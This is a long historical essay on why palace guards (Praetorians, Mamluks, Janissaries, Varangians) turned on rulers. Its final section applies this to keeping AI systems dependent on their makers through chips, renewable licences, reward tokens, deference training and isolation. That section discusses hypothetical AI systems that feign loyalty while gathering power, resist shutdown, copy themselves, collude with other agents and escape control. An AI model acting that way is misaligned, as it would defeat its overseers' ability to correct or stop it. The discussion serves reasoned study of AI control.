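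This is hard to explain if plotters simply weigh risks against rewards, since a lower chance of winning should put them off. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her later book on 110 countries, De Bruin (2021) says that counterweights breed resentment in the army and make a failed coup more likely to grow into a civil war. Soldiers may also want to act before the new force is ready. Some of the rise in coup attempts could have happened because rulers heard of a plot and created a new force in response, and the plotters went ahead anyway.

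*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that these measures gave rulers more time but did not necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt a coup. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the effect depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers. Threats from within the guards also came from both high and low ranks, as with the prefect Laetus and the soldiers who forced their way into Pertinax's palace.

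Counterweights can also weaken an army in battle, as they did in the war of October 1973. Egypt and Syria had each just received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its tanks to the Republican Guard and to two divisions that it held back, so the divisions that led its attack on Israel had older tanks. Quinlivan reports that much of the Republican Guard's T-62 force seems to have been lost in an isolated attack on the third day.

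### Severus hires a new guard

In June 193, just after Julianus died, Septimius Severus camped near Rome with his army from the Danube. According to Herodian, he wrote privately to the officers of the Praetorian Guard and promised them rich rewards if they persuaded their men to obey him. He also sent an open letter telling the men to come and swear allegiance. They were to leave their weapons in camp, as they did when they escorted an emperor to a festival, and could expect to remain the emperor's bodyguard.

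The guardsmen arrived in holiday uniform, carrying laurel branches. While they were cheering, Severus's soldiers surrounded them. Severus told them they deserved a thousand deaths, had them stripped of their belts, uniforms and ceremonial swords, and banned them from within a hundred miles of Rome. He had already sent picked men by other roads to seize the weapons in the guards' camp, so they could not arm themselves.

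Cassius Dio also describes Severus surrounding, disarming and banishing the guard, but says he executed those who had helped kill Pertinax. Speidel, a historian of the emperors' horse guard, considers Dio far more trustworthy than Herodian, who liked melodrama. Cowan (2002), in *Aspects of the Severan Field Army*, thinks dismissing Herodian goes too far, as he looked for people who had taken part in events. Only Herodian mentions the seizure of the camp, but Severus could easily have taken such a sensible precaution.

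Severus filled the guard from his own army, and later vacancies went to men from all the legions. Dio says he wanted experienced guards and a way to reward brave soldiers. But Dio complains that the change drove young Italians into banditry and gladiatorial fighting and filled Rome with soldiers who looked savage and talked like boors. Severus also created a counterweight to the Praetorians by enlarging the horse guard and stationing a new legion, II Parthica, at Albanum, a short march from the city.

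The guards protected Severus until he died of natural causes in 211. In 217 the praetorian prefect Macrinus had Caracalla murdered and took the throne. Guardsmen killed Elagabalus in 222. In 238 they helped to kill Maximinus during a siege in northern Italy, and then killed Pupienus and Balbinus, the two emperors whom the senate had chosen. Guardsmen or their officers had killed or helped to kill five emperors in 21 years, compared with four in the previous 220 years: Caligula, Galba, Commodus and Pertinax.

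The comparison is partly unfair to the new men, because the whole army had become more dangerous to emperors. Ordinary troops on the Rhine killed Severus Alexander in 235. But the comparison shows that choosing better soldiers, and soldiers who had once served the emperor's own family, did not solve the problem for long.

The legion at Albanum, a counterweight to the Praetorians, did not keep emperors safe. In the civil war of 218 it backed Elagabalus while the Praetorians fought for Macrinus. In 238 the legion and the Praetorians killed Maximinus together. Men of the legion had left wives and children at Albanum, within reach of his enemies in Rome. Severus had legalised soldiers' marriages, which gave his troops family ties that could outweigh their loyalty to a later emperor.

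### Constantine abolishes the guard, 312

By the early fourth century, emperors spent most of their time near the frontiers and had less use for a large guard in Rome. The Christian writer Lactantius, who lived through these events, says that the emperor Galerius had almost closed the Praetorians' camp by 306. The remaining soldiers killed some officials and proclaimed Maxentius, the son of a retired emperor. Galerius had threatened their jobs from a distance, with no other troops in the city to control them.

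Six years later Constantine invaded Italy with an army from Gaul and beat Maxentius and the Praetorians at the Milvian Bridge, outside Rome. He had never relied on the guard and had now defeated it, so he abolished it without having to deceive anyone or win over its officers.

### Selim III and the New Order, 1807

Ottoman sultans had a harder task, because the Janissaries were spread through the trades and neighbourhoods of the capital. In the 1790s, under a programme called the New Order, Selim III began building a separate infantry force with European-style training and equipment. He left the Janissaries in place while the new force grew, so they had more than ten years to see how it might threaten them.

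In May 1807 the garrisons of the forts on the Bosphorus mutinied, and the Janissaries joined them. The deputy grand vizier and the chief mufti supported the rising. Selim had thousands of trained soldiers but disbanded them instead of using them, and he gave up his leading reformers to be executed. These concessions removed the men who might have defended him, and the rebels still deposed him.

His cousin Mahmud II became sultan in 1808 and almost repeated the mistake. His grand vizier set up another force, the New Sekbans, and in November the Janissaries heard rumours that their corps would soon be abolished. They killed the vizier and besieged the palace. Mahmud called in 4,000 to 5,000 loyal troops, and warships shelled the Janissaries' positions. The shelling started fires that may have killed thousands of people in the city. Mahmud kept his throne but had to give up the new force.

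Mahmud also had his predecessor and half-brother, Mustafa IV, killed during the fighting. That left Mahmud as the only surviving male of the dynasty, so the Janissaries had no relative to put in his place.

### The massacre in the Cairo citadel, 1811

The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, but households of mamluks survived there, and in the eighteenth century their leaders, the beys, largely ran the province. Muhammad Ali arrived with a unit of Albanian mercenaries and became governor in 1805. The beys were his rivals and had never been his guard. In March 1811 he invited them to the citadel for a ceremony honouring his son, who was about to lead a campaign in Arabia. As they rode out through a narrow walled lane, his Albanians shut the gate and shot them. Several hundred died, and his troops hunted down others in the provinces.

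*Sultan Mahmud II's New Ottoman Army* (1971) explains why this was easier than attacking the Janissaries. The beys were a foreign military caste set above Egyptian society, while the Janissaries had branched out into other parts of Ottoman society. A guard with few outside ties has few people to defend it when its ruler or a rival decides to destroy it.

Muhammad Ali now depended on his Albanians. When he tried to teach them European drill in 1815, they mutinied and looted Cairo, and he dropped the plan. He tried again in 1820 at Aswan, far south of Cairo, where about 300 mamluks of his own household began training as officers. His attempt to fill the ranks with enslaved Sudanese failed, so he conscripted Egyptian peasants. By 1823 he had six regiments of about 3,200 men each, and his old troops could no longer stop him.

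### Mahmud II destroys the Janissaries, 1826

After 1808 Mahmud avoided an open fight for years, although he tested the Janissaries several times. In 1814 and 1815 their commander executed or arrested troublesome officers on orders from the palace. Junior officers seized and killed him, and Mahmud let it pass. In 1821 Janissary officers demanded the execution of the sultan's adviser Halet Efendi. Mahmud refused and kept thousands of mercenaries near the capital, but he let the Janissary commander and two of the officers sit in the imperial council. This gave the corps a formal say in government for about two years, which the rebels of 1622 had never asked for.

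Meanwhile Mahmud strengthened the artillery units, which had sided with the Janissaries in 1808. By 1826 there were 10,000 gunners and 4,400 men in the corps that moved the guns, and both groups were better paid than before. About thirty years later, Ahmed Vefik Efendi, an Ottoman statesman, told an English visitor that Mahmud had dismissed the Janissaries' best officers one by one, "leaving only the stupid ones in command", and had made friends of the men he removed. According to EBSCO, he also won the support of religious leaders, some of whom had helped to bring Selim down.

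In the spring of 1826 Mahmud ordered the creation of new companies of active soldiers within the Janissary corps. On the night of 14 June the Janissaries rebelled and sacked the houses of officials they blamed, including their own commander's. Most of these men had already left after a warning from the palace. The next day the sultan's supporters called on the city's Muslims to bring their weapons to the old Hippodrome, and crowds came with their imams. The gunners refused to join the revolt and shelled the barracks, which caught fire. According to one contemporary, the fighting lasted 41 minutes. Mahmud's men then executed many of those who had surrendered or fled.

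Executed Today (2011), a history blog, reports that the historian Lord Kinross and many others suspect Mahmud of deliberately provoking the revolt. The warnings to his officials fit that view, but good palace spies could also explain them. Mahmud had some sensitive orders passed on only by word of mouth, so historians may never find written proof. The Ottoman armies had also done badly against Greek rebels and Iran, so he had a real reason to want better infantry.

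Even after the victory, he kept urging his ministers to watch for Janissary plots, according to the historian Sunar. In 1833 the official newspaper printed a judge's report that two dead Janissaries had risen from their graves in a Bulgarian town and were attacking people at night, until the townspeople burned the bodies.

### Who won, and what it cost

The table sets out the attempts to replace or destroy an armed body, including the failures.

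| Ruler and year | Troops he could use against it | What it knew in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severus, 193 | His Danube army | Nothing, and it expected to keep its post | He dismissed the whole guard |
| Galerius, 306 | None in Rome | He was closing its camp | It made Maxentius emperor |
| Constantine, 312 | His army from Gaul | It was already fighting him | He abolished it |
| Selim III, 1807 | New Order troops, which he disbanded | It had watched them grow for years | It deposed him |
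| Mahmud II, 1808 | 4,000 to 5,000 men | Rumours that he would abolish it | He kept his throne but lost the new force |
| Muhammad Ali, 1811 | His Albanians | Nothing | He killed the beys |
| Muhammad Ali, 1815 | Only the men he wanted to reform | The new drill | They mutinied and he gave up |
| Mahmud II, 1826 | More than 14,000 artillerymen, and armed civilians | The new companies | He destroyed the corps |

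Rulers won when they had enough troops that the guard did not control and were willing to use them. Secrecy helped, but Mahmud won in 1826 after announcing his new companies. In every case here, the guard revolted when it could see a replacement coming, and under Osman II a rumour of one was enough. A revolt was a disaster for a ruler unless he had finished building his new force, in which case it was an opportunity. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) likewise starts from recent findings that the timing of such measures decides whether they succeed.

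These cases suggest that a ruler could safely remove a guard only once he could do without it. Galerius and Selim acted, or let their intentions show, before then. But these are famous cases, and they may leave out rulers who quietly let a guard shrink.

Mahmud could do without the Janissaries to protect him from his own subjects, but he still needed an army against his neighbours. In 1829 a Russian army took Edirne and caused panic in Istanbul. Three years later Muhammad Ali's regiments destroyed an Ottoman army at Konya, leaving no substantial force between them and the capital. The Janissaries might not have done better, since only a fraction of the men on their payroll ever went to war. In February 1833 Mahmud accepted an offer of protection from Russia, his old enemy, and by April some 14,000 Russian soldiers were camped across the water from Istanbul.

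## How often such guards turned

The Praetorians, the Mamluks and the Janissaries are famous partly because they overthrew rulers. Anyone who studies only the famous guards will conclude that guards are dangerous, so a fair test of that conclusion must include guards that stayed loyal and rulers who relied on other kinds of soldiers.

Pipes counted roughly 150 Muslim dynasties in which slaves formed an important part of the army. These would be the best sample, and a historian could count how many lost power to their own slaves. Without such a count, the evidence consists of a few comparisons between states and some statistical work on how long rulers lasted.

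### How long each guard took to turn

| Guard | Formed | First ruler it killed or deposed | First ruler it chose | Ruled in its own name | Years from formation to first killing or deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorians | About 27 BC | Caligula, AD 41 | Claudius, 41 | Never as a body, though its prefect Macrinus took the throne in 217 | 67 |
| Samarra Turks | By 833 | Al-Mutawakkil, 861 | Al-Mutawakkil, 847, together with ministers | Never | About 28 |
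| Bahriyya | After 1240 | Turanshah, 1250 | Shajar al-Durr, 1250 | 1260, under Baybars | Under 10 |
| Janissaries | Probably under Murad I (1362–1389) | Mehmed II, 1446 | Murad II, 1446 | Never in Istanbul, but their officers took over Algiers in 1659 | Between 57 and 84 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. Al-Mutasim began buying Turks before he became caliph in 833, so the gap at Samarra was probably longer than the table shows. In 1446 the Janissaries were helping a grand vizier who already wanted Murad II back, and they did not kill a sultan until 1622. Aybak, who became sultan of Egypt in 1250, had belonged to al-Salih but not to the Bahriyya, so the table dates that regiment's rule from Baybars.

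The two slave guards turned soonest. The Bahriyya killed their master's heir within six months of the master's death, and al-Mutasim's Turkish guard killed his second successor. The Praetorians served Augustus and Tiberius before they killed Caligula, and the Janissaries served several sultans before they revolted in 1446. This fits the idea that loyalty to one master is hard to pass on, but two slave guards are too few to establish a rule.

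A guard's first killing is also a poor guide to how often it killed later. By 238 the Praetorians or their officers had killed, or helped to kill, at least nine of about thirty emperors.

### Guards that mostly stayed loyal

In 988 Vladimir, the ruler of Kiev, sent about 6,000 warriors to the Byzantine emperor Basil II, who was fighting a revolt by his own generals. Basil kept them as a bodyguard because, like most rulers who chose foreign guards, he distrusted his own subjects. The unit became known as the Varangian Guard. Its men came from Rus and Scandinavia, and many Englishmen joined after the Norman conquest of 1066.

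The Varangians had a reputation for loyalty. The historian Anna Komnene wrote that when her father Alexios besieged Constantinople in 1081, an adviser told him it would be useless to try to win them over. Alexios instead bribed German mercenaries on another part of the wall, and they let him in. But the Varangians did turn on some emperors. In 1042 they joined a popular rising against Michael V, who had replaced them with guards of his own, and in 1204 they helped a courtier depose Alexios IV.

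The emperor's pay tied the Varangians to him, but they could leave, while a mamluk who disliked his sultan had few ways to do so. Many Scandinavians served for some years and took their savings home, including Harald Hardrada, who became king of Norway.

Even with a loyal guard, at least nine Byzantine emperors lost the throne to rebels or plotters between 988 and 1204, mostly to generals and nobles. The Varangians usually then served the new emperor, so they were good servants of the office but gave each emperor only limited protection.

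Pope Julius II founded the Swiss Guard in 1506 with 150 men. In 1527 soldiers of the emperor Charles V sacked Rome, and 147 of the 189 guardsmen died while the rest helped Clement VII escape. The Swiss Guard has never deposed a pope. It has always been small, and its men could go home to Switzerland. It would also gain little from killing a pope. The cardinals elect the next one, and a few hundred foreigners could hardly force their choice on the Catholic Church.

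### The slave sultans of Delhi

Muhammad of Ghor, whose armies conquered much of northern India, died in 1206 without a son. According to the chronicler Juzjani, he had said that his Turkish slaves were his sons and would inherit his kingdom. One of them, Qutb al-Din Aybak, took over the Indian territories. The slaves came to power without a coup because there was no heir to overthrow.

Iltutmish, whom this Aybak had bought, ruled from 1211 to 1236. He built up his own group of slave officers, many of whom governed provinces. In the ten years after he died, these officers and their allies removed four of his descendants: his sons Firuz and Bahram, his daughter Raziyya and his grandson Masud. The next sultan, Mahmud, lasted twenty years because he left most of the government to Balban, one of Iltutmish's slaves. Balban became sultan himself in 1266 and broke the power of his former comrades.

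Delhi had the same trouble with heirs as Egypt, but under different conditions. Its slave officers shared power with free nobles, and many of these officers lived far from the palace. Delhi is still a weak independent test, because both states' slave armies came from the same tradition.

### How long Roman emperors lasted

Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, studied the violent deaths of Roman emperors the way engineers study failures in machine parts. He took data on the 69 rulers of the unified empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, from an online encyclopedia and measured how long they ruled before a violent death. *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019) reports that 43 of them, or 62 per cent, died by assassination, by suicide or in combat. The risk of violent death was high in the first year, levelled off by the eighth and rose again after the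 twelfth. Engineers call this pattern a bathtub curve and see it in machine parts, which often fail when they are new or worn out.

Saleh fitted the data with a mixture of two probability curves. The first, with 88 per cent of the weight, describes a risk that falls with time, and the second describes deaths clustered around the fifteenth year. The second curve's 12 per cent weight corresponds to fewer than nine of the 69 emperors, so the late rise in risk is much less certain than the early danger. Under the fitted formula, the chance of a violent death in the first year is about 16 per cent.

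Ramos, Costa and colleagues (*Power laws in the Roman Empire*, 2020) object that Saleh's formula implies that every emperor would die violently if he reigned long enough. They instead treat a natural death as incomplete information. Augustus, for example, reigned for forty years without being killed, and nobody knows what would have happened later. They estimate that about a quarter of the emperors would never have died violently. Their risk curve also falls at first, then jumps at thirteen years. But the curve starts at six months, so it can't describe reigns as short as those of Pertinax and Julianus.

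Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who inherited the throne reigned longer than those who seized it or gained it in other ways, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). An emperor's birthplace made no detectable difference (p = 0.54). Inheritance may not fully explain the longer reigns, because a father who could leave his son the throne often left him a calm empire too.

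Roman emperors' reigns averaged seven years before the reforms that began in 284 and eleven years afterwards, though the difference is statistically weak (p = 0.08). The later emperors often shared power with colleagues in other parts of the empire. That probably did more to change the risk they faced than Constantine's abolition of the Praetorians in 312, since most of them seldom lived with the guard.

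Ramos and colleagues then added 106 Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175. They give 56.57 per cent as the share who did not die violently, which matches 99 of the 175. If the figure does cover all 175, about 33 of the 106 Byzantine emperors, or 31 per cent, died violently.

Saleh wrote that the "fundamental engine" of the killings lay in "the actors themselves" and not in the legions or the system of government (quoted in Georgia Tech, 2020). His data cannot show this, because they record the length of reigns and not anyone's ambition. They also do not separate killings by the guard from killings by other soldiers.

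Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, found that low rainfall along Rome's north-eastern border predicted more assassinations of emperors. They suggest that the troops there ate local food, went hungry in dry years and mutinied, which weakened the emperor's support. If so, part of the danger to emperors came from ordinary soldiers hundreds of miles from the palace.

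Estimates of how many Roman emperors were murdered vary widely. Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated* says about 20 per cent of 82 emperors were assassinated in office, while Ramos and colleagues give almost 40 per cent of the 69 emperors on Saleh's list. The two counts use different lists of emperors, and probably different rules for what counts as an assassination.

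### Counting the Mamluk sultans

Fifty people held the title of sultan during the 267 years of Mamluk rule in Egypt, for an average of 5.3 years each. Writers often give 47 sultans and an average of 5.7 years, but that count leaves out Shajar al-Durr, the child co-sultan al-Ashraf Musa and a caliph whom rebels put on the throne for six months in 1412.

Several sultans lost the throne and regained it, so there were 57 separate reigns, averaging 4.7 years. The average is misleading because nine long reigns took up about 157 of the 267 years. Half of all reigns lasted about two years or less, and 22 lasted less than a year.

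Thirteen reigns ended with the sultan's illness or apparently natural death, and two ended with the Ottoman conquest. Nearly all the others, about forty, ended when someone within the sultanate killed the sultan or forced him out. Sons did worst, and the five who succeeded their fathers between 1421 and 1461 lasted from six weeks to seven and a half months.

Many of these sultans were children or figureheads, so removing one could change very little. When officers replaced one infant with another, the same men went on governing. The count is therefore a better measure of how insecure the title was than of how often power changed hands.

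### Sultans and kings

In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) tried to connect slave armies with unstable rule by comparing how long rulers stayed on the throne in Western Europe and the Islamic world up to 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later began to last longer than Muslim sultans, partly because Western Europeans became less likely to overthrow their kings.

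Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers recruited soldiers. European kings who could not collect enough tax gave land to men who would fight for them. These landholders had their own horses, weapons and followers, so a king who wanted an army had to bargain with them. Over time the bargaining limited kings' power, and nobles who could protect their interests this way had less reason to overthrow a king. Sultans bought their soldiers abroad and had less need to bargain with local notables, who therefore gained little power to restrain them.

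On this account, slave soldiers need not be more treacherous than knights. They do harm because they free the ruler from having to consult anyone else, which is what many rulers wanted from their guards.

Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a sympathetic essay by an economic historian, says that historians have largely ignored the paper. Many of them reject the word "feudalism" altogether. Elizabeth Brown argued in 1974 that it had too many definitions to be useful, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the supposed system of lords and vassals. The essay argues that social scientists can still use the term if they define it carefully.

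The objections about dates weaken the argument more. Blaydes and Chaney trace the change to Charlemagne, who demanded troops from landholders, and to the rise of heavy cavalry. Broadstreet points out that such levies were much older, and that knights began charging with lances only in the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The gap between kings and sultans had already opened in the tenth century, so that kind of cavalry cannot have started it.

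The two regions also differed in ways unrelated to soldiers. A Christian king could have only one wife at a time, and many kingdoms came to prefer the eldest son as heir. A sultan could have many sons by different women, often with no settled rule for which son would succeed him. A brother who succeeds a brother also starts later in life, so he will reign for less time even if nobody plots against him.

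Short reigns do not prove that a ruler's soldiers were disloyal, because age and illness can also shorten reigns. The Umayyad caliphs relied on Arab tribesmen and had no slave army. Fourteen of them ruled in 89 years, an average of 6.4 years each, close to the Mamluk figure, but rebels killed or deposed only three.

### Were rulers safer without such guards?

Forced removals are a more direct way to compare states than years on the throne. The table uses standard lists of rulers. The Roman row counts the violent deaths of rulers listed by Saleh, including a few in foreign wars. The other rows count rulers whom their own soldiers, subjects or relatives killed or drove out.

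| State and period | Main armed support | Forced removals | Years per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1250–1517 | Nobles, later also paid companies | 0 | None removed |
| England, 1250–1517 | Nobles and their followers | 7 | 38 |
| Ottoman Empire, 1453–1826 | Janissaries and other household troops | 10 | 37 |
| Umayyad caliphate, 661–750 | Arab tribal armies | 3 | 30 |
| Byzantium, 988–1204 | Varangians, other guards and provincial armies | At least 9 | 24 |
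| Abbasids at Samarra, 836–892 | Turkish slave regiments and other troops | 4 | 14 |
| Delhi, 1206–1290 | Slave officers and free nobles | 7 | 12 |
| Rome, 27 BC–AD 395 | Legions and, until 312, the Praetorians | 43 | 10 |
| Mamluk sultanate, 1250–1517 | Mamluks | About 40 | 7 |

Mamluk sultans were removed more than five times as often as English kings over the same 267 years. But relying on nobles did not guarantee a king's safety. Six of England's thirteen kings in that period lost the throne at least once, and five of the seven removals came between 1461 and 1485, during the Wars of the Roses. France had a similar nobility and removed no kings, so something more than reliance on nobles must have protected them.

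The Ottoman Empire is the best evidence against blaming dependent guards themselves. Its sultans lost the throne about as often as English kings did, though they kept several thousand household troops, and later tens of thousands, in the capital. Rulers fell at a high rate in the Mamluk sultanate, where the guard was the ruling class and almost any senior officer could hope to become sultan, and in Delhi, where slaves had founded the state.

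Dependent guards seem to have been worst for rulers where guardsmen themselves could take the throne. Where the guard could only choose among members of an established dynasty, the evidence does not show that rulers were clearly worse off than those who relied on nobles. These states are a small, hand-picked sample, and they differed in many ways besides their armies.

### Size, closeness, succession and rivals

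The size of a guard does not explain these differences well. Al-Salih's corps had little more than 1,000 men when he imported it, and two hundred Praetorians were enough to break in on Pertinax. The Varangians began with about 6,000 and were mostly loyal. Size probably matters more after a ruler is killed than before, since a guard that wants to choose the next ruler must hold the capital against everyone else. The Swiss Guard and the few Germans who guarded Augustus could not have done so.

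The effect of closeness to the ruler is even harder to test, because every guard was close by definition. Rome allows some comparison, since frontier armies also overthrew emperors, although they usually had to fight their way to Italy first. Being close made a coup easier, but the Roman figures don't show that it made coups more common overall.

The evidence is strongest that guards turned when the succession was unclear. Roman emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer, and heirs in Cairo, Samarra and Delhi fell to men their fathers had promoted. A formal right to inherit was not enough by itself, since all five Mamluk sons who fell within eight months had one. An inheritance rule protects a ruler when armed men expect one another to uphold it, and the officers in Cairo expected one another not to.

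Ottoman sultans also seem to have been easier to depose when other princes were available to replace them. Only one sultan lost the throne by force between 1453 and 1617, when new sultans commonly had their brothers killed. After that practice declined, sultans lost the throne by force nine times between 1617 and 1808. The Janissaries also gained numbers and allies in those years, so the availability of princes cannot explain the whole increase. Still, Mahmud II, who was the only male left in the dynasty in 1808, kept the throne until he died in 1839.

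## Ways to make an AI system depend on its makers

Sultans tried to control everything a guard needed. The maker of an AI system, meaning the organisation that trains it and controls its operation, starts with more control than any sultan had, because it decides what the system learns, which computers it runs on and who can talk to it.

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking essay written with Humzah Khan, presents the Mamluk coup of 1250 as an early failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It treats the barracks as a training pipeline that turned raw recruits into capable and loyal servants. The mamluks should have been unable to build lasting power, because a mamluk's sons could not become mamluks and his iqta went back to the state when he died. The essay likens this to the way a chatbot loses its memory of a conversation when the conversation ends.

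According to the essay, the mamluks obeyed perfectly at first while quietly gathering power. When Turanshah threatened to purge their officers, they behaved as an AI system might if it expected its makers to shut it down. After their coup they bought and trained their own successors, which the essay compares to an AI system copying and adapting itself without human help. It concludes that the mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and act together in a crisis, and did not need superhuman intelligence.

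Al-Salih Ayyub's mamluks did not always obey him, and most of them refused to kill his captive brother. The Bahriyya regiment was less than ten years old when it killed Turanshah, so it had little time to gather power quietly.

The essay also says that the Ayyubids "took no precautions whatsoever" to make sure their mamluks behaved as intended. Humphreys (1998), in *Ayyubids, Mamluks, and the Latin East in the Thirteenth Century*, describes a more careful ruler, al-Salih, who gave the government of his provinces to men from his inner circle. Some were his own mamluks and others were free-born commanders who had proved their loyalty, and he could dismiss any of them at will.

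These precautions failed because they depended on al-Salih himself. The power to dismiss officers at will was of little use to an heir who had just arrived from the Tigris with about fifty companions. The essay's main warning, that early loyalty does not guarantee later loyalty, still holds after both corrections. But al-Salih did not lose his family's throne through carelessness, so AI makers cannot assume that being more careful than he was will keep them safe.

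### Chips, electricity and people to maintain them

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repair. Mamluks similarly depended on their masters for rations, pay and iqta. The AI system's need is more absolute, because it stops running when its computer does, whereas a mamluk could look for food elsewhere if his master stopped feeding him.

The need for computing power ties an AI system more to a whole industry than to its maker. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) follows the supply chain from chip design through factories, memory and packaging to cloud computing. A few firms dominate several of these stages, and no stage can replace another. American designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories, which in turn rely on foreign machines and materials. So most makers depend on other companies too. A copy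 of the system running on another company's computers would no longer need its maker, much as the exiled Bahriyya no longer needed Cairo once princes in Syria would pay them.

Cutting off supplies also works less well over time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that controlling a bottleneck hurts others most at first, because they cannot quickly approve new suppliers. Later they stockpile, subsidise their own industries and build parallel supply chains. The argument is about countries and companies, but the Janissaries responded similarly to bad coin and late wages, by finding other work.

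In 2026 AI systems still need people for almost everything physical. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long this will last in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI and robots. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of people involved and track their number as it falls.

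### Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them

A maker can switch off its own computers, but somebody has to decide to do it. If the system instead needs a permission that expires, it stops unless somebody renews it. That would help if the people in charge were slow, frightened or deceived.

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the American congressman Bill Foster argues for building licences into chips so that any chip found to be smuggled would stop working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

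Congress was closer to passing a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act. It would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors and warn the government if they suspected chips had reached banned users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or chips that report their position when they connect. The government would learn where a chip was but could not turn it off. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

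The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told him privately that they could do it, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. On 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

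These measures are aimed at smugglers and China, and they would bind the owner of a chip rather than the AI system running on it. A licence that a chip had to renew would still limit any system that had no other chips to run on. That limit would end if unlicensed chips became common, or if the system gained influence over whoever issued the renewals.

An Ottoman Janissary's wage was supposed to return to the treasury when he died, but people hid deaths and sold dead men's pay certificates. A renewable licence for AI chips would likewise be only as reliable as the office that renewed it. The more hospitals and banks relied on an AI system, the harder it would be for that office to refuse renewal.

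### Rewards that only the maker can give

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered building a system that wanted to collect secret number sequences, which he called cryptographic reward tokens. The makers would generate the tokens in advance, lock them away, and hand them out at a steady rate while the system cooperated. If it tried to seize the tokens, the makers would destroy the rest.

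The tokens resemble a Praetorian's pay and donatives but avoid two of their weaknesses. Otho could outbid Galba because the guards could spend his gold as easily as the emperor's, whereas only the system's makers could mint these tokens. And a guard that took the palace often gained access to the treasury, while a system that rebelled would lose its reward.

But the makers could carry out their threat only once, and would have no hold over the system afterwards. They would also have to notice the rebellion in time. The system would have to trust its makers to keep supplying tokens, as a guard had to trust his masters to keep paying him, and a stronger system could ask for more tokens in return for staying peaceful.

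Bostrom's proposal assumes that makers can give a system one exact goal. Makers now train large models on text and other data, then adjust them with reward signals. These signals are more like a soldier's drill than his pay, because they change the model during training and a finished model doesn't receive them. A maker therefore can't discipline a finished model by withholding them. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no maker runs a system on tokens like Bostrom's.

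### Training to defer, and keeping others away

Qalawun inspected his trainees' meat so that they would know who fed them. AI makers aim for something similar when they train systems to follow their instructions and accept correction. This training could fail in situations it did not cover, or someone else could retrain a copy of the system to behave differently.

The makers also have to choose whom the system should defer to. If it defers to particular people, they will eventually leave, and their successors will be in the position of Turanshah, whom his father's Mamluks killed. If it defers to the company, it can serve one chief executive after another, as the Ottoman army served the dynasty. But anyone who seizes control of the company also gets the system. The Varangians were loyal to the emperor's office and usually served whoever had just taken it by force.

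Makers do not yet trust this training enough to stop checking the results. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that finding out when people can rely on the systems' work is a crucial unsolved step. She said that checking everything slows makers down, but that if they stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over.

Makers can also limit whom a system talks to, as Qalawun did with his trainees. A maker can test a new system on computers cut off from the internet. But the maker earns money when the system talks to customers and works with their files, so the isolation usually ends at release. The most successful mamluks also left their isolation, governing provinces and writing letters abroad.

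Isolating AI systems from outsiders still leaves them in contact with each other. Cotra notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that coding agents can already start other agents, give them instructions and leave notes for them. In the Mamluk barracks, boys with no friends outside formed a bond called khushdashiyya, which later helped them plot together. It is uncertain whether AI systems would form a similar bond, but cutting them off from the public would do nothing to prevent it.

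### How long physical dependence can last

Each of these arrangements eventually ends, and makers are safe only if it lasts as long as the system could harm them. Al-Salih's hold over the Bahriyya lasted until he died. The mamluks also grew old and their iqtas became vacant, but software does not age, and its maker can keep running the same model or replace it with a stronger one. The dependence would have to last indefinitely, or the makers would need another safeguard by the time it ended. A system that wanted power could behave well until the dependence ended.

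Physical dependence would end completely with what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, which she defined in another Planned Obsolescence post in January 2026. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power supply, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and chips, and put up buildings to house the chips.

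By this definition, a population of AI systems that knew how to run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still did the physical work. Cotra thinks this requirement makes little difference, because AI companies and chip factories will race to automate their work as soon as they can. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers can be replaced.

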